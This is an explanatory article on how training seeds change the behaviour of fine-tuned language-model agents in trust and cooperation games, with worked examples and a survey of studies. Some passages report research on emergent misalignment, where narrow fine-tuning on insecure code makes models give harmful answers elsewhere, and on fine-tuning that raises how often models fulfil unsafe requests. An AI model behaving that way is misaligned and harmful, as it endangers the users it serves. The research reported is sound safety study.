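# Seed variance and the reliability of behavioural results from fine-tuned language-model agents in economic games

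## The Trust Game, fine-tuned agents and what a seed controls

Seed variance is the variation among language models fine-tuned with the same recipe but different training seeds. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen body of material. Several parts of this process are random, such as the order of the training examples, and the training seed is the number that determines how they turn out. Changing only the seed produces a second model whose behaviour may differ slightly or greatly from the first.

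Seed variance matters to researchers who fine-tune models and then measure how far they trust, share or cooperate. Most of these measurements come from economic games, which are short exchanges with exact rules and money at stake. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on different versions of documents about the people who use AI assistants, with three copies for each version. Most users wanted to help others in one version and to exploit them in another. The copies trained on the exploitative version sent less money to strangers in a trust game. To judge whether the documents caused this difference, a reader needs to know how much copies trained on the same documents differ from one another.

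### Rules, payoffs and what people do

The Trust Game comes from an experiment that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. One player, the trustor, starts with $10 and sends some amount *s* to the other player, the trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, so the trustee receives 3*s* and then chooses an amount *r* to send back. The trustor ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the trustee with 3*s* − *r*.

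Suppose the trustor sends $4. The trustee receives $12 and returns $5. The trustor finishes with 10 − 4 + 5 = $11 and the trustee with 12 − 5 = $7. Together they hold $18, $8 more than at the start, because each dollar sent adds $2 to the total and the return only changes how they split it.

In some versions, including Berg's original, the trustee also starts with $10 and would finish this exchange with $17. The extra endowment does not change the incentives, but it may well change what looks fair, because a trustee who starts with nothing is poorer than the trustor. Averages from the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

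In a single round, a purely self-interested trustee keeps everything, because returning money brings no benefit. A trustor who foresees this sends $0. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, note that this prediction also holds when the same two players repeat the game for a known number of rounds. The trustee has no reason to return money in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. When there is no known last round, the theory allows trust and reciprocity to be sustained.

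People do not play this way. In Berg's experiment, 30 of 32 trustors sent money, $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), a blog account of the study. Reputation cannot explain this, because the players played together only once and, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, in complete anonymity. The average trustor lost money, a result that *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) describes as common in later experiments too.

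*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Li and colleagues take from that meta-analysis the rule of thumb that people send about half of what they have. The usual measure of the trustee's behaviour is the return ratio, *r* divided by 3*s*. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) takes a human mean of 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114, from the same meta-analysis. The trustor breaks even at a ratio of one third. At 0.372, the trustor gets back about $1.12 for each dollar sent, so the average gain from trusting a stranger is small.

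These benchmarks depend on the protocol. According to the published highlights of *Trust games*, people send less when they play with a simulated counterpart, and trustees return less when the multiplier is lower. The first finding matters for any comparison with language models, because a model's partner is nearly always a program or a one-line description.

### Four neighbouring games

The Dictator Game removes the trustee's decision, so one player gives money and the other keeps all of it. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant in which the amount given is tripled. In the human study it cites, people sent $6.0 in the Trust Game and $3.6 in the Dictator Game, so they would have sent more than half of the money that looks like trust even with no hope of a return.

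In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. The stag is worth 4 to each of them but takes both to catch, while either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so choosing the stag depends on confidence in the other player, and neither is tempted to cheat.

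In a common-pool resource game, several players harvest from a shared stock that regrows from what they leave. In Kumar and colleagues' study, five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and the remaining fish double each month up to that limit. Ten tons each is therefore the largest equal catch that lets the lake refill completely each month.

### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and continues it, so the experimenter has to turn the game into a written prompt. Xie and colleagues tell the model that it is taking part in an experiment with an unknown partner, that it will receive $10, and that the partner will get three times whatever the model gives and may then return some. They then ask how much the model would give. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) explicitly ask for a whole number of dollars.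 A script then extracts the figure from the reply and records it as *s*.

Some replies contain no usable amount, or one above the $10 endowment. Xie and colleagues report the share of answers within the endowment as the valid response rate. It was high for most of their models but not for a Llama model with seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning can make the problem worse. Kumar and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes produced text resembling the training documents instead of a move in the fishery game. If one trained copy fails in this way more often than another, discarding its invalid replies also changes which of its decisions enter the average.

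Replies vary because the model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and the software draws one. The software divides the model's raw score *z*ᵢ for each token *i* by the temperature *T* before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). At *T* = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and near zero the software almost always draws the top-scoring token. Xie and colleagues set *T* to 1 to get diverse decisions, while Mannekote and colleagues set it to 0.05 to get replicable ones.

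At a temperature of 1, a single answer tells us little about a model, so Kumar and colleagues average 24 sampled answers for each scenario. At 0.05, the answers mostly agree because one model keeps giving its most likely answer, so their agreement is not evidence of reliability. To measure how much money a model expects back, Kumar and colleagues avoid sampling altogether. They offer five ranges as answer options and average the midpoints, weighted by the model's probability for each option.

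One-shot play ends after one exchange. In the repeated game of Xie and colleagues, the trustor starts each round with a fresh $10, and the prompt reports what happened in the previous round. Li and colleagues ran ten rounds against a program that always returned 0, 50 or 100 percent of what it received. They cleared the conversation each time and supplied a summary of the partner's past returns. Kumar and colleagues showed the model a record of three or ten exchanges between its partner and earlier players, then asked for one decision, which resembles repeated play but is not.

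Small changes in a prompt's wording can outweigh other effects. When the program returned everything, a trustor could earn at most $300 over the ten rounds. Li and colleagues told o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to maximise profit, and it earned 33 percent of that, which is what a player gets by sending nothing. With an instruction to seek risk, the same model earned 97 percent without any retraining. A comparison between trained copies therefore needs the same prompt for all of them, including the sentence that states the goal.

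### Ways to fine-tune a player

Most of these studies fine-tune a model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, unchanged. For each weight matrix *W*, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their scaled product to it: *W* + (α/*k*)*BA*. Here *k* is the rank, the width of the thin matrices, and α is a scaling factor. A square weight matrix with 5,000 rows has 25 million entries, while its two thin matrices at rank 32 have 320,000 in total. Kumar and colleagues used rank 32 and a scaling factor of 64 on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The trained matrices together form an adapter, and the original model plus an adapter makes one trained copy.

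What the adapter learns depends on the training signal. The most direct signal is *supervised examples of play*, each of which pairs a game prompt with a move. Training raises the probability of that move, so a model trained on many examples of trustors sending $8 will tend to send $8. The interesting test is therefore how it plays in a game, or with a partner, that was not in the examples.

To fine-tune an agent on *synthetic documents*, researchers have another model write articles, reports and forum threads that present some claim as true. They then train the agent on the raw text by next-token prediction, the same objective used to train the original model. Kumar and colleagues produced 12,358 training documents for each of four versions of the world, matched so that only the motive attributed to AI users differs. The documents describe why people ask for help with tasks such as a literature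 review or a product strategy. The training objective does not score transfers of money, so any change in Trust Game play is a side effect of what the model has learned about people.

In *reinforcement learning on game payoffs*, the model plays, a program computes its earnings, and training makes the better-paid moves more likely. What the model learns then depends largely on its partner. If the trustee always returns a fraction *q* of what it receives, a trustor who sends *s* earns 10 − *s* + 3*qs*, or 10 + (3*q* − 1)*s*. Training pushes *s* towards $10 if *q* is above one third and towards zero if it is below. At the human average of 0.372, sending everything earns only $1.16 more than sending nothing, which is a weak training signal.

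Researchers can also use reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Before the fishery game, Kumar and colleagues gave every model 100 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correctly formatted tool calls, to reduce broken replies. So their fishery players had gone through one more stage of training than their Trust Game players.

### Training, sampling and simulation seeds

A seed is the starting number a computer uses to produce random-looking choices, and the same seed produces the same choices again. A study of fine-tuned players uses seeds at several stages, and papers often call them all just "seeds".

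| Seed | What it fixes | In Kumar and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Chance during fine-tuning: the adapter's starting values, the order of the data, dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the adapter) | Three runs per condition |
| Sampling seed | The draw of tokens when a finished model answers | 24 sampled answers per Trust Game scenario |
| Simulation seed | Chance within one multi-agent game played by finished models | Five fishery simulations per trained copy |

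If three trained copies each play 100 Trust Games and send $3, $5 and $7 on average, the experiment has 300 games but only three training outcomes. Another thousand games with each copy would make those three averages very precise, but a fourth copy's average would be as hard to predict as before. Counting the 300 games as 300 independent results is therefore pseudoreplication.

Training another copy takes more computing time than running another game, so it is tempting to rely on many games from few copies. One training run in Kumar and colleagues' study took 22 to 30 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. In the fishery, each condition had 15 runs, from three training seeds with five simulation seeds each, so a statement such as "none of the 15 groups lasted twelve months" rests on three trained copies. The comparison group of original models had five runs from a single checkpoint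 (one saved state of the model). That checkpoint had also been through the formatting stage, so it is itself one outcome of one training run.

Copies of a model trained with different seeds may also behave differently. Kumar and colleagues report that, in the Dictator Game, giving by the models trained on exploitative users varied considerably between training seeds.

"Seed" also has meanings unrelated to random numbers. Some papers on groups of agents use "seed agent" for an agent that experimenters place in a group to see how the others respond. Kumar and colleagues run an experiment of this design, with one differently trained agent among four ordinary ones. They also use "seeds" for the 1,625 everyday scenarios from which they generated their documents. In Yan and colleagues' paper, the nine "seed values" are starting guesses for the return ratio. The phrase "five seeds" in a methods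 section could mean any of these, and readers can learn how many times the researchers repeated the intervention only from the number of training seeds.

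## Why one training recipe produces different players

Two copies trained with the same recipe start as the same model, because the new adapter has no effect until training changes it. Training then introduces small random differences, which the training data often don't remove. In a game, a slight difference in probabilities can lead to a large difference in money.

### Random inputs to training

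In standard LoRA, the matrix *A* starts with random values and *B* starts at zero. Their product is zero, so at the first step every copy plays exactly like the original model. Write *G* for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the full weight matrix, meaning the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The gradient for *A* is proportional to *B*ᵀ*G*, which is zero at the start, so the first step moves only *B*. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, that step changes the weight matrix by

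−η(α/*k*)² *GA*ᵀ*A*.

The factor *A*ᵀ*A* lets through only *k* directions of the layer's input. With 5,000 inputs and rank 32, a copy starts learning through 32 random directions in a 5,000-dimensional input space, and another training seed gives it a different 32. Later steps also train *A*, but the copies have already diverged by then.

Batch order matters because each batch's gradient depends on the weights produced by the batches before it. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of two batches, *H*₁ and *H*₂ are their curvature matrices (how fast each gradient changes as the weights move), and η is the learning rate, swapping the batches changes the weights after both steps by about η²(*H*₂*g*₁ − *H*₁*g*₂). This difference is tiny for one pair, but a run contains many pairs. Most recipes also lower the learning rate towards the end, so a late example moves the weights less than it would have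 earlier.

Dropout adds a new random choice at every training step. Some recipes leave it out, so the training seed does not control the same things in every study.

Rounding is a source of variation that the seed does not control. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. In 16-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2,048 and then adding 1 again gives 2,048, because each sum rounds back to 2,048. Adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel threads, and some routines combine the parts in whatever order they finish. Two runs with the same training seed can therefore differ in their last digits, and later training steps can enlarge that difference.

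### What the training data leave open

These disturbances can matter because the data need not lead every copy to the same behaviour. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

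Let θ be the adapter's weights, *L*(θ) the training loss and *m*(θ) the average amount the copy sends in a Trust Game. Training adjusts θ to lower *L*. If some change in θ alters *m* but leaves *L* the same, the data don't favour either version, and the random inputs determine which one training produces.

The adapter of a copy trained on documents about exploitative AI users could encode the claim that AI users exploit others, or that people in general do. Both claims might predict the next word of the documents about equally well, but only the broader one implies sending less to a stranger who has never used an AI assistant. The uneven Dictator Game giving among Kumar and colleagues' antisocial copies would fit this account.

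The clearest demonstration comes from much smaller models. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 six-layer models from scratch on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

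The models' final pretraining losses all fell within a 5 percent band. After fine-tuning, the median model got 89 percent of new single-group problems right, but accuracy on mixed problems ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Models that failed on mixed problems had fitted the fine-tuning task as well as models that succeeded. Pretraining loss also predicted mixed-problem accuracy poorly. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, 2 were among the 15 best on mixed problems, about as many as a random draw would give.

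This spread comes from pretraining, which a study of game-playing agents usually does not repeat. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of their models 14 times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. The spread was much smaller for models that were clearly good or clearly bad on mixed problems, and large only for models near the boundary between the two. If that pattern holds for large models, three fine-tuned copies of one base model may agree closely, while three copies of another differ widely under the same recipe.

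An underspecified training task can still produce a narrow range of behaviours. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative solutions by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task that makes models misbehave more widely. They found no strong runs with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. They varied schedules rather than seeds and searched only for better behaviour, so the result is evidence against a wide range of behaviours but does not rule it out.

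### Small shifts near a threshold

Two copies can be almost identical internally and still play very differently. Suppose a copy chooses only between "send $5" and "send $0", and let *d* be its raw score for sending $5 minus its raw score for sending $0. At temperature *T*, it sends $5 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)). Suppose one training seed gives *d* = 0.2 and another gives *d* = −0.2.

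| Temperature | Mean sent, *d* = 0.2 | Mean sent, *d* = −0.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.75 | $2.25 | $0.50 |
| 0.5 | $2.99 | $2.01 | $0.99 |
| 0.05 | $4.91 | $0.09 | $4.82 |
| Greedy (always the top score) | $5.00 | $0.00 | $5.00 |

Suppose two copies of a model, fine-tuned with different seeds, choose to trust with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 1, so they behave like similarly cautious players. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely action, so the first copy always trusts and the second never does, even though neither copy's weights have changed.

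The effect reverses far from the threshold. With scores of 3.2 and 2.8, the same distance apart as before, the copies send $4.80 and $4.71 at a temperature of 1, and greedy decoding shows no difference. Greedy decoding can therefore exaggerate seed variance or hide it, depending on how far the base model is from the threshold. Readers cannot tell which has happened if a study reports only greedy answers.

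A result from a different field looks like a crossing of this kind. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek and tested them with greedy decoding. One test asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. For one configuration, changing only the training seed cut the share of true statements labelled correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, but did not affect the other two classes. They interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer from "true" to "unknown", not a loss of reasoning ability. The answers seem to support this interpretation, though comparing the raw scores for the two labels would test it directly.

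They also trained one configuration three times and got overall scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The low-scoring copy failed to produce the requested answer line on 41 percent of items, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others. But all three almost always reasoned in Greek. Seed variance therefore depends on the measure as much as on the model, so agreement between three copies on one measure is little evidence that they will agree on another.

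### Feedback between players

Learning can also enlarge a small difference if each player's best move depends on what the other has learned. In a Stag Hunt where a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare 3, a player whose partner plays Stag with probability *q* earns 4*q* on average from playing Stag, so Stag is the better choice only when *q* is above 0.75.

Now let two players learn together, both starting with the same probability *p* of playing Stag. Raising one's own probability changes one's expected payoff at a rate of 4*p* − 3. A simple learning rule adds a tenth of this to *p* at each update:

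*p*(new) = *p* + 0.1(4*p* − 3), which is the same as *p*(new) − 0.75 = 1.4(*p* − 0.75).

Each update increases the distance from 0.75 by 40 percent. A pair that starts at 0.77 moves to 0.778, then 0.789, and always plays Stag from the eighth update on. A pair that starts at 0.73 moves to 0.722, then 0.711, and always plays Hare from the eleventh. Each player then earns 4 per game in the first pair and 3 in the second. The difference between the pairs' probabilities of playing Stag has grown from 0.04, which a change of training seed could easily produce, to 1.

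Real learners estimate payoffs from a limited number of games, so the outcome is even less predictable. If a player tries Stag 100 times against a partner who plays it with probability 0.77, Stag has more than a one-in-four chance of averaging less than 3, in which case the first update will wrongly shift the player away from Stag.

The instability arises only when the partner is also learning. Against a fixed partner who plays Stag 90 percent of the time, the rate is 4 × 0.9 − 3 = 0.6 for both learners, and both end at Stag. Using a fixed partner can therefore remove this source of seed variance, but it makes the game less realistic. The mechanism matters most for reinforcement learning on game payoffs.

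Agents whose weights stay fixed can also diverge, because early events in a simulation enter later prompts. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this without fine-tuning the models. Twelve agents running on the same model play the Donor Game, in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Each agent first writes itself a strategy. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new ones write their strategies with the survivors' strategies in the prompt. The simulation runs for ten generations.

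Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in a shorter version of their paper, plot five runs for each of three models from 2024. Runs of the same model ended with very different levels of wealth for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, while cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o runs. They attribute the divergence to the strategies that the first agents happened to write. This is plausible because a generous first generation leaves the next one both more wealth and more generous examples.

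The variation here came only from chance in the simulation, since no training seed was involved. A researcher who runs one such simulation for each of two trained copies therefore cannot tell from different outcomes whether the copies themselves differ. GPT-4o's uniform decline shows that the size of this problem depends on the model, so a researcher has to measure it for the model being studied.

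### How large seed effects are in fine-tuned models

Several studies outside games have measured how much models trained with the same recipe differ. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model for classifying text, on 13 tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE language benchmarks, using five training seeds per task. The standard deviation across seeds (which the paper calls variance, although its formula includes a square root) ranged from 0.07 percentage points on a task about duplicate questions to 18.22 on SuperGLUE's RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

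Mean accuracy on RTE was 69.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 18 points, and guessing would score about 50 percent. A spread that large is hard to explain by small random variation around the mean. It looks as though some runs learned the task and others failed, in which case the mean does not describe how any of them performed. For example, three runs at 84.5 percent and two at 47.3 would give the same mean and standard deviation.

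Copies with the same average score can also give different answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by only 0.24 points, yet two copies disagreed on about 5 percent of the questions on average. Similarly, two trustors could send the same average amount while trusting different partners. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the paraphrase task MRPC, where they report average accuracy of 90 percent but say two copies were both right on only 52 percent of items. These figures are inconsistent, because two copies that are each right on 90 percent of items must both be right on at least 80 percent.

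No seed number, including the popular 42, did best across the tasks tested. The larger spreads among the classifiers may not carry over to game-playing agents, because a classifier usually gets a new output layer with random starting weights, while a fine-tuned language model keeps its old one.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour rather than accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two everyday instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds. After each pass through the data, they gave every copy 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

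The share varied most for Llama trained on Dolly for four passes, from 0.73 for one copy to 0.82 for another. Fraser and colleagues report this example at a temperature of 0.7, so random sampling of the answers also contributes to the difference. Sampling alone would give each score a standard error of at most 2 points, and five scores would typically span about 4.6 points. The observed span of 9 points is about twice that, but it is also the largest of about 20 such comparisons, so part of it is probably luck.

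Fine-tuning raised harmfulness well above the original model's level for every pairing, and the direction of this main effect did not depend on the seed. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness stayed far lower. Higher temperatures made the Llama copies more harmful on average, but this smaller effect was less reliable, and a researcher with a single copy at each temperature could have concluded the opposite.

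Of these studies, the closest to economic games is one on cognitive biases, because many of its tests ask the model to make a choice. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three training seeds. They scored 32 biases from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shows the bias usually seen in people and a negative score means it shows the reverse. The table gives some of the results for OLMo trained on the Tulu-2 dataset. The last column is for an existing version of OLMo that its developers fine-tuned in full, without LoRA.

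| Measure | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status-quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Negativity bias | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Endowment effect | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −0.01 |
| Framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (a knowledge test) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The standard deviation between copies averages about 0.10 over the 32 biases and reaches 0.44 for status-quo bias. A researcher who trained only the third copy would report that the model prefers the status quo, while one who trained only the first or second would report that the model avoids the status quo. Knowledge scores hardly varied, so checking them would not have revealed this difference.

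Itzhak and colleagues combined the three copies' scores by averaging them and by taking a majority vote on whether the bias was positive, negative or neutral. The averages correlated with the scores of the existing fully fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. In more than two-thirds of cases, either the vote matched the direction of the existing model's bias or the average and median did not differ significantly from its score.

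A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between biases, though they call these correlations strong. A majority vote also discards the size of the scores. For status-quo bias, the vote is "negative" because two of the three copies are negative, while the average is −0.23 and the existing model is close to zero. For the endowment effect, all three copies have a large negative score and the existing model shows no effect, so agreement between seeds is not evidence of what a slightly different recipe would have produced.

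Their main conclusion is that the base model shapes these biases more than the instruction data do. The trained models separated better when grouped by base model than by dataset, with silhouette scores of 0.104 and 0.028 respectively, where 1 would be perfect separation. Both scores are low, so models trained from the two base models still overlap a good deal.

Seed effects can also be small. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) trained five copies of GPT-2, a small model, to strengthen a grammatical preference. The preference rose by 0.73 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the effect was in the predicted direction for every seed in every condition. Underspecification would predict a small spread here, because the training directly targeted the preference being measured.

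Training on documents and then testing in a game is closer to the opposite situation. So is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with two training seeds each. For each seed, they trained one copy on insecure code and one on secure code, then compared the two on a ten-point alignment scale.

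DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed significant misalignment with both seeds, and three other models showed it with only one. Llama-3.1-70B, one of those three, had a difference of 0.99 points with the first seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the second, which was. Llama's results varied less between seeds than DeepSeek-V3.1's, but its effect is closer to the significance threshold. Its two results differ by 1.07 points, while DeepSeek-V3.1's results of 3.06 and 4.42 differ by 1.36.

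Part of the spread may come from timing. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the models about every five steps and looked for the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. For Qwen3-235B, that was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. If a behaviour appears late and develops quickly, copies that would eventually behave alike can look very different when training stops.

Other work on emergent misalignment is less informative about seeds. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the baseline misalignment rate has a mean of 18 percent and a standard deviation of 19, but the runs mix five models with five seeds, so most of that spread could come from the models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very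 different ways. Two copies of one model that differ only in training seed might also misbehave differently, and a single overall score would not show this.

### Which causes experiments have isolated

To isolate a cause, an experiment has to change one random input and hold the others fixed. Most of these studies change a single seed that sets several inputs. In the runs by Itzhak and colleagues, for example, the seed changed both the batch order and the starting values, and the recipe also used dropout. This design measures the total spread in results but can't show how much of it each input causes.

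To separate the effects of starting values and data order, an experimenter can train a copy for every combination of several of each, then check whether certain starting values do well whatever the order. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites an earlier study of BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, in which both inputs contributed to the variation after fine-tuning. Yang and Park tested the combinations in pretraining, using the starting values and data orders of ten of their models. Neither input predicted success by itself, because a good result depended on the particular combination. If fine-tuning works the same way, a researcher cannot find "good" starting values and expect them to work with other data.

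Yang and Park also tested what separates their good models from their poor ones by training two poor models to reproduce a good one's internal representation and then fine-tuning them. Accuracy on mixed problems rose to 28 and 27 percent. When a poor model was trained to reproduce the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 7 percent. The decisive difference between these small models is therefore in their internal representations, not in anything visible in their answers before fine-tuning. A similar transfer between copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, raised accuracy on a reasoning test from 0.256 to 0.403.

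The argument that dropout and rounding cause different play is based on how training works rather than on experiments that isolate them. Rounding would be easy to test by training twice with the same training seed, since any remaining difference would come from arithmetic or some other uncontrolled part of the system.

Thresholds and feedback can enlarge small differences because of the arithmetic of choice and payoff, but whether they explain a particular gap between two fine-tuned copies of a model has to be tested. To check for a threshold effect, researchers can compare the copies' raw scores for the competing moves. To check for feedback, they can train the same copies against a fixed partner and against a learning one, which would show how much of the gap depends on the partner's learning.

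## Agents trained on the games themselves

In some games, copies trained on the game's own payoffs differ little between seeds, because every copy learns to defect. But in games with more than one stable outcome, copies that differ only in training seed can finish at opposite extremes.

Three studies use reinforcement learning. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) rewarded a small model for following moral rules. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained models to steer what another player learns. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) looked for a kind of cooperation that greedy players cannot exploit.

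Two more studies train on supervised examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked solutions to a game. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), Hsing, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on arguments for cooperating.

| Study | Base model and training | Opponent during training | Training seeds | Spread reported |
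|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | Gemma-2-2b; PPO with LoRA | Tit-for-tat program, or a second learning model | 5 | Averages, with 95% intervals on some tests |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Gemma-2-2b; PPO with LoRA | A second learning model | 5, or 10 for three baselines | 95% intervals |
| Piche and colleagues | Mainly Qwen-2.5-7B; GRPO or Advantage Alignment, with LoRA | The model's current or earlier versions | 8 in the main comparisons, 3 or 1 in others, not stated for the comparison of model families | Standard deviations, and a training curve for each seed |
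| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o; supervised, through OpenAI's service | None (the examples assume fixed beliefs about the opponent) | None mentioned; apparently one copy per preference | Standard errors across repeated sessions |
| Hsing and colleagues | Qwen3-14B; supervised, with LoRA | Nine preset strategies, in the games that produced the training text | None mentioned; apparently one copy per dataset | ± figures across repeated games |

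PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods. PPO trains an extra component to predict future payoffs, while GRPO compares each attempt's payoff with the average payoff of other attempts.

### Mixed players and split outcomes

Tennant and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, except that a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5. They called the moves "action1" and "action2" in the prompt so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the game. In the simpler version of the experiment, the opponent is a tit-for-tat program, which copies the other player's previous move.

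The model learned to defect when it was rewarded with its own points from the game, and to cooperate when it was rewarded with both players' combined points. When the only reward signal was a 3-point penalty for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, the model almost entirely stopped doing so.

The fourth reward combined the game's points with the fine. Tennant and colleagues report that the agent learned to "Cooperate or Defect with equal probability across the five runs", while still avoiding defection against a cooperator. That description could fit very different sets of trained copies.

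Suppose ten trained copies cooperate 50 percent of the time on average. They could be ten mixed players, each cooperating in about half of its decisions, or five copies that always cooperate and five that always defect. Under these payoffs, the two groups can also have the same average score. Two mixed players make all four combinations of moves equally often, so each averages 2 points per round. If each copy in the second group plays against itself, the cooperators earn 3 and the defectors 1, which also averages 2.

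The spread between copies does distinguish the two cases. If every copy makes 100 independent decisions, the cooperation rates of ten mixed players will have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 53 for the split copies. An eleventh mixed player should also cooperate about 50 percent of the time, while an eleventh copy in the split case will almost certainly have a rate near 0 or 100 percent.

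Players who flip a coin each round cannot explain the result of Tennant and colleagues, because they would defect against a cooperator half of the time. Two explanations remain:

- **Reciprocity.** All five copies may have learned to copy their partner's last move. Each training episode started from a random pair of previous moves. Two players who copy each other then cooperate forever, defect forever or alternate, depending on the start. If all starts are equally likely, this gives 50 percent cooperation without any seed variance.
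- **A split.** Some copies may always cooperate and others always defect. The defectors would rarely break the rule, since tit-for-tat stops cooperating with them. Five copies cannot split evenly, so "equal" would have to mean something like two against three.

The published learning curves break the agent's moves down by the opponent's last move, but they average over the five runs, so both explanations would produce about the same curves. In either case, half of the moves would be cooperation after the opponent cooperated, and the other half would be defection after the opponent defected.

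A later test against a random opponent is more informative, because a reciprocator would still never defect against a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues report that models trained on anything other than the purely moral rewards broke this rule more often in that test. This is evidence for a split among the copies, but the test also used new names for the moves, so the copies may have failed to carry over what they had learned. Separate cooperation rates for the five copies would have settled the question.

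### Runs that settle in different equilibria

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained more copies for the game of Chicken because they expected split outcomes. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve. Each gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The game has two stable outcomes in fixed moves (pure equilibria). In each, one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and neither can gain by changing their move alone.

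As a baseline, they trained pairs of ordinary learners together. Every run settled in one of the two equilibria, so they used ten training seeds instead of five to estimate how often each occurs. They don't report the split, but the players' average payoffs of 2.00 imply that five runs went each way, since each run is worth either 3 or 1 to a player.

The ±0.58 printed with this average is labelled a standard deviation in the text and a 95 percent confidence interval in the table. The table is probably right, because five payoffs of 3 and five of 1 have a standard deviation of about 1.05 and, by the usual approximation, a 95 percent interval of about ±0.65. A reader who took 0.58 for the standard deviation would think the runs varied much less than they did.

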